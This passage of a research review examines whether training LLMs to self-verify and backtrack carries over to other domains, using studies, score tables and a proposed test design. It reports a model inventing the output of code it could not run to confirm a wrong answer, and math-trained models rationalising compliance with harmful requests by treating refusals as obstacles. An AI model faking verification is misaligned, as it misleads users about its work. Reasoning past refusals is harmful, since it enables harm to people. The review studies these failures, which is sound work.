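| The trained skill works elsewhere unchanged | Without further training, the model corrects more of its mistakes in the new domain than a control model with the same training minus the checking, and it loses this advantage when it cannot recheck |
| The recipe works on new data | Repeating the training with data from the new domain does better than ordinary training on the same data |
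| The phrases of checking appear elsewhere | Words such as "verify" become more common in the new domain, whatever happens to the answers |
| Scores rise for another reason | The gain remains when the model cannot recheck, or a control model that learned only the answer format gains as much |

Wu and Raghunathan retrained the verifier on science, so their results on science questions support only the claim that the training recipe carries over beyond mathematics. *LogicTrack* likewise built new training data for logic.

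Answer format affects scores because marking software usually looks for the final answer in a set place, such as inside a box. A correct answer written elsewhere gets no credit. Training on mathematics can teach a model to use the box, which raises its biology score even if it has become no better at biology or at checking its work.

### Reinforcement learning in one domain

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. They used 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" subjects, including medicine, law and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere.

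A few extreme results largely determine these averages. Outside their training domains, the models ranged from a loss of 27.9 points to a gain of 24.3. Excluding the three models that lost more than 23 points changes the average to a gain of 1.3, and also excluding the model with the largest gain changes it to a loss of 0.3. Eight of the 18 models became worse in their own training domains.

The existing models differed in many ways besides their training domain, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, each on 40,000 problems from one domain. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. Mathematics training helped with code, but neither mathematics nor code training helped with the knowledge-intensive subjects. The copy trained on those subjects improved at mathematics but got worse on the knowledge-intensive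 benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to subjects such as law and medicine having too little reasoning in common.

The starting model also matters. When Hu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. They treat this as the same pattern because the gap between the two figures was about 5 points for both models. However, the Llama model's gain outside mathematics, though small, was statistically significant.

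Some of the scores probably reflect problems with the answer format. PubMedQA consists of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe, so random guessing would get about a third right. One Llama model scored 3.3% before training on finance and 1.3% afterward. Both scores are so far below chance that we can learn almost nothing about its medical reasoning from the drop.

### Imitation and the model's own text

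Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other areas. They then trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One learned by reinforcement learning, another imitated long reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B, and the third imitated solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its reasoning mode off. The table gives the average of the published scores in each group of tests.

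| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Imitating long traces | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Imitating short solutions | 32.2% | 44.1% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

"Other reasoning" covers science, programming, medical exam questions and planning for AI agents. "Other tasks" include following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. The paper reports 60.0% for reinforcement learning on "other reasoning", but the four scores it lists average 51.0%.

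Nearly all the improvement that imitation brought in reasoning outside mathematics came from the planning test. The original model scored 10.7% on it, and the three trained models scored between 65% and 69%. The model trained to imitate short solutions did best, so this gain did not require long traces full of checks. On the medical questions, the original model scored 37.6%, the two imitation-trained models about 35%, and the model trained by reinforcement learning 40.2%.

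Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain in other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. The index can mislead when the gain in mathematics is small. On other reasoning tasks, the copy that imitated short solutions has an index of 742, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning has an index of only 80, even though it scores higher.

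The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the better transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it wrote itself. It reports that on-policy training helps in both reinforcement learning and supervised learning. Imitating another model's text changed the model's internal activations and token probabilities much more than on-policy training did, including on unrelated tasks. The finding favours methods such as S²R, which builds its examples from the model's own attempts.

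### How long the training lasts

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that short training runs make imitation look worse than it is. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long mathematics traces from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through 20,480 examples, the model was much better at mathematics, little better at science and programming, and worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it had improved in all these areas.

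The next table compares this result with that of the copy that imitated long traces in the earlier study. Both studies used the same original model and teacher.

| Test | Huan and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 500 problems | 60.4% → 85.0% | 77.8% → 95.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6% → 55.9% | 44.1% → 63.3% |
| Programming | 29.7% → 21.9% | 37.5% → 55.1% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% → 42.3% | 64.2% → 68.9% |
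| Recognising false statements | 35.7% → 2.3% | 54.7% → 72.8% |

Training length cannot be the only reason for the different results, because the scores differ before any training, by 19 points on recognising false statements. A score of 2.3% on what is normally a yes-or-no test suggests that the software often failed to find a usable answer. The studies' findings on reinforcement learning also differ. When Ren and colleagues compared it with imitation using the same number of updates, imitation did better on all five reasoning tests, though they did not match the total compute.

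During the eight passes, scores outside mathematics typically fell and then recovered. Responses at first grew much longer and repeatedly explored unproductive paths, then became shorter. Correct responses contained more self-verification as accuracy recovered, but this does not show that the checks caused the recovery.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, longer training instead widened the gap between mathematics and other domains. Their starting model had already learned to write long reasoning traces, while Ren and colleagues' model was still learning to do so. Model size may also matter. Ren and colleagues' training improved a 14-billion-parameter model broadly, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or became worse.

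To find out what transfers, Ren and colleagues trained models on long Countdown puzzle traces, which contain a lot of trial, error and backtracking but little mathematical knowledge. Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 77.8% to 91.5% on MATH, from 44.1% to 53.0% in science and from 37.5% to 43.8% in programming, but fell from 64.2% to 61.3% in following instructions. A 20-billion-parameter InternLM model that was initially weaker at reasoning gained less than one point on MATH.

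Ren and colleagues suggest that the gains carried over because the models learned procedures such as backtracking. This is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison model trained on equally long Countdown traces without backtracking. The models may have benefited from learning to write long solutions or present answers in the expected format.

*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that removing traces that often branch into new approaches improved results by an average of 3.6% on five reasoning benchmarks. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that poor transfer after imitation may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than a basic limit of the method.

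### From puzzles to mathematics

The broad tests measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the models corrected more mistakes. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on four kinds of logic puzzle and tested it on mathematics. They first trained it to imitate a DeepSeek model's successful puzzle traces, then used reinforcement learning. A classifier labelled each passage of the OLMo model's traces as, for example, a calculation, a check or a backtrack.

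Before this training, the model's solutions to hard mathematics problems contained an average of 0.1 checks and almost no backtracks. After it imitated the puzzle traces, they contained 4.0 checks and 0.4 backtracks. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised checks to 5.6 but cut backtracks to 0.08. The researchers suggest that the model had become better at choosing the right approach to the training puzzles, so backtracking seldom changed the result on them.

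To preserve less common ways of solving a problem, they added a novelty bonus. For a correct attempt, the reward became

R + 0.1z

where R is the ordinary reward and z measures how surprising the attempt is to a frozen copy of the model, compared with other correct attempts at the same puzzle. Incorrect attempts received no bonus, so the model could not earn it by writing strange text that led nowhere.

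| Training | Hard olympiad problems, pass@1 | Hard olympiad problems, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 16% | 9.4% |
| Imitating puzzle traces | 2.7% | 23% | 27.0% |
| Then ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% | 29.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2% | 36% | 28.5% |

Training without any mathematics problems clearly improved the model's performance in mathematics. Backtracking may not be the main reason, because most of the improvement on AIME came from imitation, which also made the model's short solutions much longer.

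The bonus restored backtracking to its earlier level, but the evidence that this helped is weak. Of the 100 olympiad problems, 16 were solved only by the model trained with the bonus and 9 only by the model trained without it. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. On the 16 problems solved only with the bonus, just 3 of the 24 successful attempts contained the recovery patterns the researchers were looking for. These patterns were even rarer in failed attempts (8 of 488), but the other 21 successful attempts did not contain them.

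### Checking phrases in other subjects

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on a single problem about how many photons it takes to break the hydrogen bonds in a piece of DNA. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the model scored 37.6%, compared with 31.7% after training on 8,000 mathematics problems. The model could not have learned much biology or law from one problem, so the training must have drawn on abilities or knowledge it already had.

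The gain depends heavily on how the original model was measured. It scored 30.3% on the full test, which makes the gain 7.3 points. On a smaller sample of questions, the paper reports 4.7% for the original model and 38.4% for the trained one, a gain of 33.7 points. Since 4.7% is below what random guessing would achieve, the larger gain probably comes partly from learning to answer in the required format.

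Li and colleagues then counted how often checking phrases appeared in each subject. "Verify" was more common in mathematics, while "re-evaluate" was more common in science and engineering. "Wait" appeared often in computer science, but largely because the questions themselves used the word. The researchers found no direct connection between self-verification and better reasoning.

Two of their examples show why such counts can mislead. In one, the model had to calculate the force between two copper coins if the charges on protons and electrons differed very slightly. It did not account for the 29 protons in each copper atom, so its answer was 841 times too small. It then wrote a Python program to check the calculation, followed by a made-up output that matched its answer. The model could not run programs, and the code would have given a completely different number, around 2 × 10¹⁷.

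In an engineering question, the model calculated a water depth of 0.055 metres, which was not among the options. It wrote that it would re-evaluate the problem, but it only restated 0.055 and chose 0.0803 as the closest option, although 0.0605 was closer. By luck, 0.0803 was correct. Someone counting verification phrases would record this as a check followed by a right answer.

### Finding explanations

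In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) studied abductive reasoning, or finding the explanation that best fits the evidence. They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on general tasks of this kind and tested them on 11 others, including medical questions and debugging. The reward was the average of scores for answering correctly, covering the evidence, and reasoning from the evidence to the explanation instead of the other way round. Another language model gave the last two scores.

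Average accuracy rose by 7.4 points over the original models and by 2.7 points over models rewarded only for correct answers. The table shows the average of the four models on three of the tests.

| Test | Original | Reward for correct answers | All three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 36.8% | 38.6% | 40.6% |
| Debugging machine-learning code | 24.2% | 25.2% | 26.7% |
| Murder mysteries | 23.7% | 48.4% | 51.4% |

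The murder mysteries contribute about 2.5 of the 7.4 points. They normally have two suspects, so guessing would score about 50%. Training brought the models up to roughly that level, and much of the gain may come from giving a usable answer. The improvements in medicine and debugging are smaller but harder to explain this way, since the models rewarded only for correct answers had similar practice with answer formats.

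Salimi and colleagues did not reward backtracking, but when they used a language model to rate the amount of it in one model's traces, the average rating rose from 0.69 to 0.93 with rewards for correct answers and to 1.09 with all three rewards. They do not report how often backtracking corrected an answer. They also gave two of the models a similar amount of reinforcement learning on general reasoning problems, which lowered average accuracy by 0.8 and 1.7 points. The transfer therefore seems to depend on whether the new tasks require a similar kind of reasoning.

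### Open-ended tasks

Many real tasks have no single right answer to check against. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight leading models to write new trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and one correct answer, and could not copy a published item. Other language models judged the questions, and each of the eight then explained its failures and tried again.

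The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but the models retried only the questions that the judges had rejected, so the score could not fall. An answer key had the same effect in the experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised. Simply asking for another attempt worked about as well as two of the three forms of reflection.

When a retry failed, it had the same type of fault 85% of the time, compared with 75% expected by chance. One model submitted a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly claiming that it was not part of the test, then submitted it again with the same claim on its second attempt. The five reasoning models had no advantage over the three others, as both groups improved by about 22 points on average. None of the models had special training for this task, so the study does not test whether self-verification training would help.

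More recent models still have trouble acting on the problems they notice. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 400 rebus puzzles, which represent words or phrases with pictures and the arrangement of text. In 33% to 67% of the traces where a model noticed a conflict with the evidence, it made no effective revision afterward.

Where the researchers could compare a model's answers before and after revision, accuracy rose for all 11 models. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and changed 5.9% of its right ones to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 58.4%. The results are less informative for models that show little of their reasoning, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose visible traces averaged only 105 characters.

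### Backtracking and safety

Backtracking can also help a model withdraw a harmful response. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), Zhang, Chi and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to write a special token if its response became unsafe, then start again. The model gave unsafe responses 1.5% of the time, compared with 6.1% for a similar model without backtracking. Because the training examples included unsafe text and safe replacements, this is evidence that the recipe works with a new kind of training data.

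Learning to backtrack in mathematics does not bring the same benefit. Ren and colleagues found that training on long mathematics traces made three models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning had a much smaller effect. The models often began with a warning, then produced reasons to answer anyway, for instance that the request might be for educational purposes. Such rationalisations appeared in 6% of responses before training, 31% after training without the long reasoning, and 67% after training with it.

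The researchers suggest that the models learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and came to treat refusals as obstacles too. If so, a habit that helps in mathematics can carry over to other tasks and do harm, because reconsidering a refusal is different from correcting an error.

### Why checking differs between domains

A check is useful only if it is likely to reject a wrong answer. If a model occasionally slips in multiplication, it can redo the calculation and will probably not make the same slip. But if it has learned the wrong date for a treaty and gives that date in 90% of attempts, recalling the date again will confirm the error 90% of the time. By Yu and colleagues' formula, such a check could help only if it rejected fewer than 10% of right answers.

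The model may be able to catch a factual error if it knows another relevant fact. For example, it might notice that a treaty's supposed date is before one of the signatories was born. It could also look up the date, but then the correction depends on outside information.

Most professional fields include both problems that a model can check by reasoning and problems that depend on recalling facts. A model assisting a doctor can recalculate a dose from a patient's weight, but it may repeatedly misremember whether two drugs interact. In legal work, a model can recount the days until a filing deadline, but it cannot use logic alone to work out whether a later court overturned a decision. A single score for medicine or law can therefore obscure the fact that a model has improved on only one kind of problem.

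AI agents, which carry out tasks using software, often receive useful outside feedback, such as error messages. But backtracking in its reasoning does not undo an agent's actions. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file may be unable to reverse that, so it needs to check before acting.

The signals that a model's reasoning has gone wrong may not transfer well either. For instance, a probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on school mathematics did little better than chance on logic questions.

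Training in each new domain requires a reward, which is harder to provide when answers can't be marked automatically. Multiple-choice questions can be, but they also reward guesses. If a model knows half the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, it gets 62.5% right on average, and a fifth of those right answers are guesses. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever reasoning came before the lucky guesses. For open-ended answers, developers can use another model as a judge, but its mistakes become part of the reward. DeepSeek's work on proofs needed expert graders to get started.

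### A test that would isolate self-verification

A clean test would compare two copies of a model, trained on the same mathematics problems with the same compute. One would learn to check and correct its work, and the other would train only on solving problems. Both would then practise the answer formats of the new domains on a few hundred easy questions, with no examples of checking. This would remove much of the advantage of learning where to put the answer.

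The evaluator would then test both copies on new domains without further training, once with rechecking allowed and once stopping at the first answer. The effect of self-verification training on later corrections would be

(T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

where T is the accuracy of the copy trained to check, C is the accuracy of the control copy, 1 means that rechecking is allowed, and 0 means that it is not. If rechecking raises T from 60% to 66% and C from 60% to 61%, the effect is 5 points.

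Each domain should include questions the model can work out again and questions that depend on memory. In medicine, these could be dose calculations and drug interactions. If the skill transfers but cannot repair missing knowledge, the effect should be larger for the calculations. The evaluator could then repeat the memory questions with a reference text available. If rechecking now helps, the model had the skill to check its answers but lacked the information.

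Such a test needs many questions. If rechecking changes the correctness of 10% of answers, the effect measured on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. An effect of 5 points would be clear, but one of 2 points could easily be noise. The other tests in the earlier protocol, such as blocking checks that come before the first answer and planting errors, would also apply.

To test whether the training method also works in a new domain, researchers could train two more copies of the model on data from that domain, one with self-verification training and one without. If self-verification training helps only when it uses the new domain's data, developers will need suitable examples and rewards for each field.
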